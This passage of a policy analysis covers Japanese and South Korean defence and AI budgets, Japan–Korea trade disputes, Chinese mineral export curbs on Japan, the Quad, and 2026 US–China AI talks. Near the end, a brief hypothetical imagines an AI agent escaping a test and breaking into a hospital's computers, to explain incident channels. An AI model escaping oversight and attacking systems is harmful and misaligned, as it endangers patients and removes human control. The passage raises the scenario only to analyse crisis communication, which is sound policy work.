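South Korea's government proposed raising the military drone budget by almost 20%, training half a million "drone warriors", and spending more on AI and automated monitoring on the ground. These are growth rates and plans, so they do not show how much of the defence budget goes to AI.

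South Korea's civilian AI budget is easier to measure. The government plans to spend 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) on AI and chips in 2027, nearly double the amount for 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*). *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) lists the three main areas as semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that use AI. This money is separate from the defence budget and equal to 29% of it. But President Lee Jae Myung wants to use AI to turn the armed forces into a "smart, elite force", so some of the results should reach the military.

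SIPRI's totals for Taiwan, Australia, India and China do not separate AI from other defence spending, and growth in the total is a poor guide to growth in AI spending. India's increase in 2025, for example, was partly due to its conflict with Pakistan that May. India's revised budget for military aircraft was 50% above the original.

### Where Japan's drone money goes

Japan's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency, which buys equipment for the armed forces, wanted cheap drones to shoot down other drones. It required a Japanese-made system and an established production base in Japan. Thirty-eight companies submitted proposals, and the agency chose one from the Japanese firm Terra Drone for testing in July 2026, according to the company's announcement (*Terra Drone Selected for Japan's ATLA Interceptor Drone Rapid Acquisition Program*, sUAS News, 2026). By late August, Terra Drone had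 won a tender to supply interceptors to the navy (Bell, *Terra Drone wins Japanese drone contract*, 2026), and the agency had also signed a mass-production agreement for 3D-printed interceptors (Chavez, *Japan approves mass production of 3D-printed interceptor drones*, 2026).

This is weaker evidence that higher spending favours national suppliers than it looks, because the amounts are small. In its 2027 request, *防衛力の変革に向けた予算* (2026), the Defence Ministry asks for ¥7.6 billion for interceptors, plus an amount to be decided later. It also asks for ¥292.2 billion for 17 MQ-9B surveillance drones, which the American company General Atomics makes, according to Shephard Media's *Japan's FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline*. The drones account for 79% of the roughly ¥369 billion in priced items in the request's section on uncrewed systems.

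The American share will probably fall once the ministry prices its other drone projects, many of which involve Japanese development. But Japan has bought smaller American drones too. Its 2025 budget included ¥4 billion for six V-BAT systems from Shield AI, according to Naval News' *Japan requests largest-ever defense budget for fiscal year 2026*. So far, Japan seems most interested in domestically producing the cheap drones that it would lose quickly in a war and need to replace.

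Domestic production may even suit Washington. ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026) reports that Chinese imports dominate Japan's commercial drone market and that experts expect Japan to struggle to make drones entirely at home. Motors and batteries from a new Japanese supplier would therefore replace Chinese parts more often than American ones, and the supplier could also sell to other allies.

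Compatibility depends more on software than on who builds the drone. SHIELD alone is due to have ten types of drone, which could become incompatible with one another, let alone with American systems. The 2026 budget includes ¥2.3 billion to test controlling different types at the same time. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries later won a contract for such a test, probably with that money (Bell 2026, *MHI scores POC multi-drone contract*). If the control system uses standards that American forces can also use, a Japanese supplier need not hinder cooperation.

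Japan faces a similar choice over AI for its joint military headquarters. The Defence Ministry wants a system that combines data, displays the situation and helps commanders choose targets. To get one quickly, it plans to use existing foreign technology while strengthening Japanese alternatives. Officials told the Associated Press that the foreign technology could include American AI, possibly combined with Japanese systems.

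The ministry also wants an "AI orchestrator", a platform that would choose among several models for each task based on the task's difficulty and secrecy. It might send a hard but unclassified question to an American model and keep secret material on a Japanese one. If Washington cut off access to the American model, the platform could switch to another, though perhaps a weaker one. This hedge would let Japan work closely with American suppliers at less risk.

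### Where South Korea's fighter money goes

South Korea's military AI spending is harder to trace to particular companies. The KF-21 fighter shows how the country divides an advanced programme between Korean and foreign firms, although it isn't mainly an AI project. In September 2026, the government proposed spending 3.3 trillion won on the fighter in 2027, nearly two and a half times as much as in 2026.

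Most of the money goes first to South Korean companies. Under contracts signed in June 2024 for the first 20 aircraft, Korea Aerospace Industries received about 1.96 trillion won to build them. Hanwha Aerospace received about 560 billion won for 40 engines, and Hanwha Systems about 110 billion won for the radars. The engines made up about a fifth of the total. They are General Electric's F414, an American design that Hanwha Aerospace makes under licence, so some of that money goes to the United States. Indonesia is a junior partner in the aircraft's development.

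The radar is South Korean because the United States refused in 2015 to license four important technologies for the aircraft, including radar. South Korea developed its own radar, and Hanwha Systems was producing it about ten years later. This fits Farrell and Newman's prediction that allies will build alternatives when Washington cuts them off, and it shows how long that can take.

The American engine still gives Washington a say over which countries can buy the KF-21. The 2027 budget proposal includes more money for aircraft propulsion, so higher spending could eventually remove that dependence too. For now, South Korea remains a large customer for American weapons. Parliament cut the ministry's proposed defence budget by a net 622 billion won, mainly because a stronger won had made foreign weapons cheaper.

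South Korea is also spending to gain more control over its alliance with the United States. Currently, an American general would command the two countries' combined forces in a war. South Korea aims to take over that role by 2029, and its budget for this and other steps towards self-reliance will rise 32% in 2027, to 11.9 trillion won. This spending on self-reliance should make the two forces more compatible, because a South Korean general could not command American troops without networks that both armies can use. The budget includes a new information system for their joint headquarters.

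Japan's biggest joint development project is a fighter it is developing with Britain and Italy, without the United States. Its 2026 budget includes ¥160.2 billion for the fighter, about three times the ¥52.8 billion for a missile interceptor it is developing with the United States. The fighter partners are all American allies, and the project gives them more experience of building advanced systems together but less reason to accept American conditions.

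### Technology agreements with Tokyo and Seoul

In October 2025, the United States and Japan signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal. IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026) describes the progress statement they published a year later. The two governments said they would hold more talks on AI, develop best practices for industry standards and encourage other countries in the region to adopt trusted AI. They also plan to combine American AI models with Japanese robots and industrial data, beginning with exchanges, joint research and a supply chain study.

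The US reaffirmed a $20 million commitment that Japan intends to match, but the combined $40 million is only about 6% of what Japan budgeted for SHIELD in 2026. A partnership between the US Department of Energy and Japanese ministries is much larger, at $1 billion, and already has 11 joint scientific teams working on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and automated laboratories.

These projects are civilian and depend more on science budgets than on defence spending. The commitments IANS describes do not guarantee Japan access to restricted American models, so the agreement gives Japan more American research partners but does little to remove the risk allies discovered in June 2026.

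The United States signed a similar memorandum with South Korea the day after its deal with Japan. Kim (2026), in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, proposes a larger role for South Korea because its strengths in semiconductors, manufacturing and digital infrastructure could help connect American innovation with real-world use. This is plausible, since American developers need memory chips and factories where they can test industrial AI. With its 21.3 trillion won, South Korea could also contribute a lot of its own money.

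But Japan is offering something very similar. If Washington deals with Tokyo and Seoul separately, the two could spend public money competing to be the preferred place to put American models into robots. If the three governments instead agreed on common formats for industrial data, a company could train a robot in one country and use it in another.

### Is it the money or the threat?

Among the five American partners in the table, faster growth in defence spending does not go with closer cooperation. Australia has had the slowest spending growth since 2016 but does the deepest joint work on military AI, through AUKUS. Taiwan had the fastest growth in 2025, yet it has no defence treaty and is not a member of Pax Silica. India spends more than any American ally in Asia and still avoids formal alliances. Five countries are too few for a statistical test, but institutions and diplomatic status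 seem to matter more than budgets.

A shared sense of threat explains Japan's actions better. Worry about China helped drive the military build-up plan that Japan's government adopted in December 2022, and could also have encouraged its export controls seven months later, without either policy causing the other. Ahram Online's *Global military spending surges on insecurity* reports that Lorenzo Scarazzato, a SIPRI researcher, sees higher spending in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as a reaction to perceived threats.

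His colleague Diego Lopes da Silva told Asia Pacific Defence Reporter that allies such as Australia, Japan and the Philippines are also spending more because of "growing uncertainty over US support" and pressure from the Trump administration. Fear of a common enemy should encourage allies to buy shared systems, while doubt about US support should encourage them to buy equipment they can use without American permission. An ally responding mainly to American pressure might buy more American weapons. Japan and South Korea are making all three kinds of purchase, so their total spending is a poor guide to how well they will cooperate.

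The effect of higher defence spending also depends on whether allies fear the same country. South Korea's spending growth in 2025 went largely to missile defence and the ability to strike North Korea. That makes it a stronger military partner for the United States but gives it little extra reason to stop selling chips to China. Japan worries about both China and North Korea, so it is more likely to tighten its technology controls as its military spending rises.

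## How do rivalries in Asia affect cooperation on AI?

Japan and South Korea both rely on American protection and supply things that AI chips need, but they have long quarreled over Japan's colonial rule of Korea. Rivalry between allies should make cooperation on AI harder, because each has a reason to withhold technology from the other. In 2019, for example, Japan restricted exports of chip materials to South Korea. Allies should find it easier to cooperate when they share a rivalry with China, because states that fear the same country benefit from one another's strength. Japan faces that rivalry too, and China has restricted mineral exports to it since late 2025.

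### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and Japanese companies used Korean forced labour during the Second World War. In late 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered two of them, Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, to compensate victims. The Japanese government objected that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. The court held that the treaty did not cover damages for abuses under an illegal occupation.

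On 1 July 2019, Japan announced tighter export rules for three materials that South Korean electronics firms used. Its stated reason was that South Korea did too little to stop sensitive goods from being resold. Yoshihide Suga, the chief cabinet secretary, denied that Japan was retaliating, but the South China Morning Post reported that he also blamed South Korea for failing to resolve the labour issue. The court rulings therefore probably played some part in the decision.

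Japan still allowed the exports, but from 4 July its firms needed a separate licence for each contract. Previously, they could use one licence for many shipments. In August, Japan also took South Korea off its list of trusted export destinations, according to CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls.

Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, measured the effect by comparing Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of those materials to other countries and of other products to South Korea.

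| Material | Main use | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Effect on Japanese exports to South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydrogen fluoride** | Etching and cleaning wafers | 32% | Down 88% |
| **Photoresist** | Light-sensitive coating for printing circuits | 88% | No fall |
| **Fluorinated polyimide** | Films for flexible screens | 21% | No fall |

The 88% figure comes from a model in which the restrictions lowered the natural logarithm of export values by 2.111. Since e^−2.111 is about 0.12, Japan exported about 12% as much hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, by value, as it would have without the restrictions.

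Customs records show no fall in the other two materials, but they group restricted and unrestricted types together, which could hide a fall in the restricted ones. Japan restricted only the photoresist for EUV lithography, and in December 2019 it also began to allow three-year licences for some photoresist sales. A shortage of the most advanced type could therefore have been brief and still have mattered to the factories that needed it.

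South Korean firms found other suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose 95%, and Makioka and Zhang suspect that some of it went on to South Korea. Japanese companies also produced more inside South Korea. Dumas (2021) writes in *Japan-South Korea’s Rivalry* that Japan's export restrictions threw the electronics industry into disarray, but the lasting damage to South Korea seems to have been small.

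Japanese exporters of hydrogen fluoride did worse, with sales to South Korea in early 2021 still about 85% below the 2017 level, after allowing for other trade. This fits Farrell and Newman's prediction that a state which uses a chokepoint against an ally will push that ally towards alternatives. Japan is an American ally, so buying AI materials only from American allies would not have protected South Korea.

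### An intelligence agreement and a settlement

The dispute soon spread to defence. Since 2016, Japan and South Korea had shared military intelligence directly under an agreement called GSOMIA, which is most useful for tracking North Korean missiles. In August 2019, Seoul announced that it would let the agreement end in November. It argued that Japan could hardly call South Korea untrustworthy on exports and still expect it to share military intelligence.

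The United States pressed Seoul to change its mind, and Seoul did so hours before the agreement would have expired. Without GSOMIA, South Korea and Japan would have had to pass more of their intelligence through Washington, which is slower. The delay would be serious because a missile can reach Japan in about ten minutes.

The trade dispute lasted until March 2023, when South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol offered a compromise on forced labour. A South Korean foundation would compensate the victims with donations from South Korean companies, so the Japanese firms would not have to pay. Some of the surviving victims at first refused the money. Japan lifted its restrictions on the three materials that month, South Korea dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization, and the two governments fully restored GSOMIA. Japan put South Korea back on its list of trusted destinations in July.

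The following month, the two countries' leaders met President Biden at Camp David and agreed to consult one another on common threats. They also planned a pilot early-warning system to share information about supply-chain disruptions and prepare for economic coercion, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

### Does fear of abandonment bring them together?

In *Alignment Despite Antagonism*, the political scientist Victor Cha calls Japan and South Korea a "quasi-alliance", meaning two states that have no alliance with each other but share an ally. He argues that they cooperate more when both fear that the United States will abandon them, and are freer to quarrel when it seems reliable. They are also likely to quarrel when one feels much more exposed than the other.

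Cha based this argument on the Cold War. Japan and South Korea grew closer after 1969, when President Nixon told Asian allies to do more for their own defence and withdrew a division from South Korea. Relations worsened in the early 1970s as Japan and the United States improved their ties with China, which worried Seoul more than Tokyo. The fall of South Vietnam in 1975 alarmed both governments, and relations recovered.

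More recent events fit the theory less well.

| Period | American commitment | Cha's theory predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2019** | In doubt, as President Trump cut back joint exercises and demanded far more money from South Korea | Cooperation | Export restrictions, though GSOMIA survived |
| **2023** | Firmer under President Biden | Friction | A settlement and the Camp David agreement |
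| **2025–26** | In doubt again | Cooperation | Frequent meetings and new economic agreements |

Only the latest period clearly supports Cha. His theory could still explain 2019 if Japan was less afraid than South Korea, which may be true because Prime Minister Shinzo Abe got on well with Trump. But the theory becomes hard to test if its supporters can decide afterwards who was afraid. The 2023 settlement probably owed more to Yoon, who had made better relations with Japan a priority, and to North Korea's missile tests.

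An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains the quarrels between Japan and South Korea as moral hazard, in which insurance encourages people to take risks. Both countries have American protection and know that Washington regards neither as an enemy, so a dispute between them carries little risk. This explanation implies more friction when the American commitment is firm, so the events of 2023 count against it too.

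The main public evidence for 2025 and 2026 is a series of statements by the American, Japanese and South Korean foreign ministers. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement from the Trilateral Meeting* (2025), they promised to cooperate on AI, quantum technology and supply chains, and to continue a dialogue on economic security. A year later, according to Prokerala's *US, Japan, South Korea boost tech ties* (2026), they agreed to set up a new mechanism for economic security consultations, strengthen the early-warning system, cooperate more on semiconductors and link their national laboratories more closely.

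South Korea, Japan and the United States also meet often. Their foreign ministers met twice in July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) and again in September and October. In October they signed a memorandum on maritime and economic cooperation in the Pacific Arctic, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korean, US, Japanese FMs reaffirm 'resolute commitment' to complete denuclearization* (2026). Officials from a joint secretariat met in Washington between the ministers' meetings.

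All this is consistent with Cha's theory but doesn't prove it, because the United States took part in every meeting, and Japan and South Korea may have attended mainly to please Washington. The actions of Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, are better evidence. He kept the 2023 settlement he had criticised in opposition, and visited Tokyo in August 2025 on his way to his first meeting with Trump.

The statements don't reliably show how safe the allies feel. The United States called its defence commitments "ironclad" in both years, but Trump had ordered smaller exercises with South Korea a month before The Korea Times' *Korea, US, Japan reaffirm N. Korea's denuclearization goal, urge dialogue* (2026) quoted the second statement. The promises on AI are also vague. The 2025 text includes no AI project, budget or deadline, and the clearest additions in 2026 concern supply chains.

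### What China stopped selling to Japan

In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and lead to a Japanese military response. China demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused. On 6 January 2026, China tightened its restrictions on sales of dual-use goods to Japan. *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026) pointed out that China did not specify which goods the restrictions covered. Japanese companies therefore could not tell which orders would arrive.

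Chinese trade data gave a clearer picture by July, when Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* broke the data down by mineral.

| Material | Uses | Chinese exports to Japan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dysprosium and terbium** | Powerful magnets | None |
| **Yttrium and scandium** | Aerospace and, for yttrium, chipmaking equipment | None in unmixed form |
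| **Tungsten** | Cutting tools and a chipmaking gas | Some products stopped early in the year |
| **Gallium** | Radar and specialised chips | Some products stopped from January to April |
| **Molybdenum powder** | Missile parts | None |
| **Germanium and graphite** | Optics, chips and batteries | No significant change |

China has also banned sales of dual-use goods to 40 Japanese organisations, including a defence research institute and subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric.

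Some gaps in the table may not be punishment for Takaichi's remark. China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country in April 2025, and its last shipment of dysprosium or terbium to Japan was in October, before she spoke. But Japan was clearly getting worse treatment than the United States and Britain. American and British firms could still get enough critical minerals in September 2026, although they paid more and filled in more forms, according to *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026).

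The Chinese foreign ministry says the controls are meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). Many of the minerals have military uses, but Japanese carmakers also depend on tungsten tools, and the timing suggests that Beijing wanted to punish Japan for Takaichi's remark. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) judged that China had chosen measures severe enough to hurt Japan but not to bring in the United States.

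### Did chip supply suffer?

China's curbs on tungsten exports were the most direct threat to AI chips. Factories use tungsten hexafluoride gas to deposit the metal that forms tiny connections inside a chip. *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) reported in June that two major Japanese producers of the gas planned to suspend production in July as their stocks ran down, and had warned customers including Samsung. The gas cost three times as much as a year earlier, partly because chipmakers wanted more of it.

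Chinese pressure on Japan could therefore have reduced the supply of South Korean memory, although South Korea was not involved in the dispute over Taiwan. This gives Seoul a reason to help Japan find other sources of tungsten. South Korean officials can also see what might happen to their own industry if they spoke about Taiwan as Takaichi did.

Yttrium was still scarce in the autumn. It cost $9 a kilogram inside China and at least $1,150 outside it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of a Financial Times report (Наумова, *FT*, 2026). Japan had enough for only a few months. Officials and trading executives warned that a shortage could then disrupt chip production as well as the car and defence industries (EconoTimes, *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning*, 2026).

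These reports show that prices rose and stocks shrank, but they describe lost chip production only as a risk. There is also no public evidence that the dispute slowed the training or use of AI models. Japan had made some preparations since 2010, when China cut off rare earth exports to it during an earlier dispute. Mitsubishi Materials, for example, now gets about 70% of its tungsten from recycling.

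### What allies did for Japan

Other governments helped Japan mainly by investing in future supplies. In August 2026, the US Defense Department said it would put $174 million into a gallium plant in Australia that the Japanese and Australian governments are also backing and that should produce 100 tonnes a year. The G7 countries pledged to depend on no single country for more than 60% of their rare earths by 2030. Japan, the United States and the EU had already announced a minerals partnership in a February *Joint Press Statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). Australia and Japan also agreed to consult each other about economic coercion, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Japan expand cooperation on AI, supply chains and resilience*.

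These projects could make the next cut-off less harmful, but mines and refineries take years to build. An early-warning system does not help much once everyone knows what is missing. In the short term, Japan needed an ally to share its own stocks or persuade China to resume exports.

It asked the United States to do the latter. In October, the Financial Times reported that the two governments had consulted several times and that Tokyo hoped American companies would lobby for it too. A month later, Takaichi attended a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, where Trump sat beside President Xi Jinping. The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026) reports that she did not get a meeting with Xi and that her only one-on-one talks were with Russia's president. Trump may have raised Japan's case in private, but there was no public sign of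 a result.

Cha and two colleagues have proposed a stronger response called collective resilience. Under this plan, described in CSIS's *Leveraging U.S.-Japan-ROK Trilateralism for Critical Mineral Policy Cooperation*, countries that depend on China would jointly threaten to withhold goods that China needs and cannot easily replace. Japan and South Korea have suitable goods, such as photoresist and advanced memory. But China could retaliate against every country that joined, so South Korea would have to risk its own trade over a Japanese remark about Taiwan. In Snyder's terms, South Korea would risk entrapment by Japan, even though the two countries are not allies.

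Chinese pressure has not driven Japan away from the United States. Takaichi kept her position on Taiwan, and Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology three days before the Shenzhen summit opened. This fits the idea that a shared threat strengthens cooperation, but it is only one case, and Japan was already one of the closest US partners in Asia.

### India and the Quad

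India and China are also rivals. At least 20 Indian soldiers died when the two armies fought on their disputed border in 2020, and China is the main arms supplier to Pakistan, India's other rival. Yet India avoids military alliances because it does not want to join other countries' wars or depend on one protector. It works with Australia, Japan and the United States in the Quad, a partnership without a defence pledge.

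When the Quad's foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026, they welcomed Pax Silica as a "pillar of our shared economic security agenda". The Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement* (2026) also announced a framework for coordinating investment in critical minerals and expressed "grave concerns" about economic coercion and arbitrary export restrictions. It mentions China only in the names of two seas, which made it easier for India to sign. According to Adnkronos' *Quad Foreign Ministers Agree to Deepen Cooperation with ASEAN*, Japan's foreign minister raised the mineral restrictions again at a Quad meeting in July.

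India joined Pax Silica in February, mainly to get better access to American technology. India has its own AI models and many software engineers, but Bhandari identifies computing power as its main constraint, and the computing power it does have comes from Nvidia and Google chips. When India signed, Pax Silica's offer of technology had no licensing conditions, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule.

Bhandari nonetheless expects India to hedge. He thinks that if India excludes Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei in telecoms, and not because Washington asked. In March 2026, he wrote that the United States should assure buyers it would not withdraw its technology arbitrarily. Three months later, Washington cut off all foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models. India still signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, perhaps because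 it had no other source of comparable chips.

India's independence limits what its partners can safely share. Its electronics industry uses a lot of Chinese technology, and Bhandari notes that Indian firms may choose cheap Chinese hardware for AI too. Its armed forces use many Russian weapons. An American official might reasonably worry that secrets would leak to China or Russia through this equipment. India has also made no promise to fight alongside the United States, so American commanders have less to gain from building military AI with India than with Australia.

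The Quad's plans reflect these limits. The members intend to share real-time information about ships, starting in the Indian Ocean, where all four want to monitor Chinese vessels. But their next steps on digital technology are to work on communications standards, hold a workshop on digital identity and discuss training standards experts. The May statement does not offer India restricted AI models or joint development of military AI.

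India could get more access to American AI technology without joining an alliance if it offered safeguards, as the Abu Dhabi company G42 has done. For example, it could keep Chinese equipment out of the data centres that run the most sensitive American models. That would reduce the risk of leaks but give the US government more control over Indian infrastructure, which India's policy of independence is meant to avoid.

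## Can allied blocs and agreements with China coexist?

Allies can keep chipmaking machines from China without its consent, but they need some kind of agreement with Beijing to stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model. Strategists disagree about when to seek one. Some want democracies to secure a lead in AI and then negotiate from strength. Others want early talks because they think an exclusive bloc speeds up the race.

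### Lead first or talk first?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should lead in AI. Under his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and delay its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better by accepting the same terms. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

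Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI that is far more capable than people, so racing to build it is a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either finishes. He wants the United States and China to each set binding safety standards for their own companies, as they do for medicines. Each would benefit from its own standards whatever the other did, so neither would have to trust the other at the start. They could then press other countries to follow.

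Supporters of the entente can answer that safety standards slow down a country's companies, so a government that expects its rival to ignore such standards will be tempted to weaken its own. A lead would give democracies time to test their systems and something to offer or withhold in negotiations.

An example with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a coalition is 3 months ahead of China and needs 6 months to make a powerful system safe. Export controls delay China by d months, but being shut out leads Beijing to spend more and test less, which recovers r months. The coalition's lead is then

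3 + d − r

so it has enough time only if d is at least 3 months more than r. If the controls delay China by 8 months and it recovers 2, the lead is 9 months. If China recovers 6, the lead is only 5 months, and the Chinese system also arrives with less testing. Amodei's strategy assumes that r is small. Tegmark's objection would survive even then, because he doubts that a few extra months would be enough.

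The example treats the coalition as a single developer. If a second American company is one month behind the first, a 9-month lead over China doesn't give either of them 9 months for safety work. In September 2026, however, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that they were slowing development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Leading companies can therefore use some of their lead to be cautious. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which suggests he wouldn't wait indefinitely.

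A large lead could also be dangerous in itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects if they thought the rival was about to become dominant. A Chinese government that expected an "eternal 1991" would have a strong reason to attempt such sabotage.

### The talks before Shenzhen

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Most of the work on AI took place in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York on September 20, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The United States proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and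 China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump was meanwhile rejecting new guardrails in public, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments' summaries, published on 25 and 26 September, both included a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence".

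If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick call could correct this. But American officials would first have to know about the escape, which depends on the company telling them. They would then have to admit the failure and perhaps reveal what the agent can do. The White House summary does not define an incident, so each side can decide for itself whether to call.

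A channel is also of little use if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he wanted no "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

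### What did the Shenzhen summit settle?

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In his account, neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

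The official Chinese account does not mention this pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular talks on AI (September)** | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Incident channel (September)** | Agreed | Agreed |
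| **Human involvement in major military operations (November)** | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| **Human control of AI in general (November)** | Part of Bessent's plans for the dialogue | Xi called for it |

The two leaders may well have agreed on the military pledge in conversation, since it resembles what Xi said about human control. But neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The word "major" in the pledge could exclude a single drone strike. "Involved" could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves a hundred targets in a minute, and an outsider could not tell from the wreckage how closely the officer had reviewed the target.

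Presidents Biden and Xi made an earlier, narrower pledge in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their official accounts. The Shenzhen pledge would cover many more decisions, but the only public evidence for it is an interview with one American official.

Trump and Xi also held a three-way meeting that day with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks that could include the dangers of new technologies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*. The analysis describes no commitment on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump's personalised diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit* (2026) also found no sign that the three leaders had narrowed their differences on AI.

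The timing suggests that a bloc does not rule out all agreement with China. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to AI chips the day after. Xi still met Trump three days later and called for cooperation on AI safety. Both governments can apparently separate modest safety talks from technology controls, perhaps because they give up so little by talking.

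But the same events offer little support for negotiating from strength. The United States had most of the world's AI compute but obtained only a dialogue, a telephone line and an unwritten pledge. This may be because it didn't ask for more. Trump treated new guardrails as a threat to the American lead, whereas Amodei's strategy would use that lead to obtain a wider bargain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both countries believe in AI's competitive value.

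### Where were the allies?

No American ally took part in the talks between Trump and Xi, though allies make many of the chips and machines that the two governments are arguing about. Most European leaders' complaints were about Ukraine. The Europeans met in Berlin on the day of the summit, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the three leaders' meeting "first and foremost a photo op".

For allies in Asia, Taiwan matters more. Trump told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to Xinhua. Earlier presidents have said the same, so this was not a concession. But allies that depend on Taiwanese factories still worry when an American president says it in a friendly meeting without them.

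According to Snyder's theory, conciliating a rival can make allies fear abandonment, as Edward Grey worried it would before 1914. The US could also trade away export controls in an AI agreement with China, even though Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms have given up sales because of those controls. Washington could reduce allies' fear by telling them beforehand what it intends to offer China, but there is no public sign that it consulted them about AI before Shenzhen.

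### Declarations with and without Washington

Allies have also signed several broader texts on AI, many of them without the United States. None of the texts below is legally binding.

| Text | United States | China | American allies that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call to action on military AI**, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed | Many, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands |
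| **Political declaration on military AI**, from February 2023 | Led it | Did not sign | Most of NATO, Australia, Japan and South Korea |
| **Blueprint for military AI**, Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Many, including Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea |
| **Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI**, Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Many, including France, Germany, Japan and Canada, but not Britain |
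| **Principles for military AI**, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea, among others |
| **Paris Call for AI Safety and Security**, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | France and Canada, among six countries |

At a meeting in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted.

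His own government signed anyway, as did Britain and South Korea. They may have done so partly because the principles describe what careful armed forces already intend to do, so signing them means giving up little. The principles do not prevent the dilemma he described, because the United States, China and Russia, which have perhaps the most ambitious military AI programmes, have not signed.

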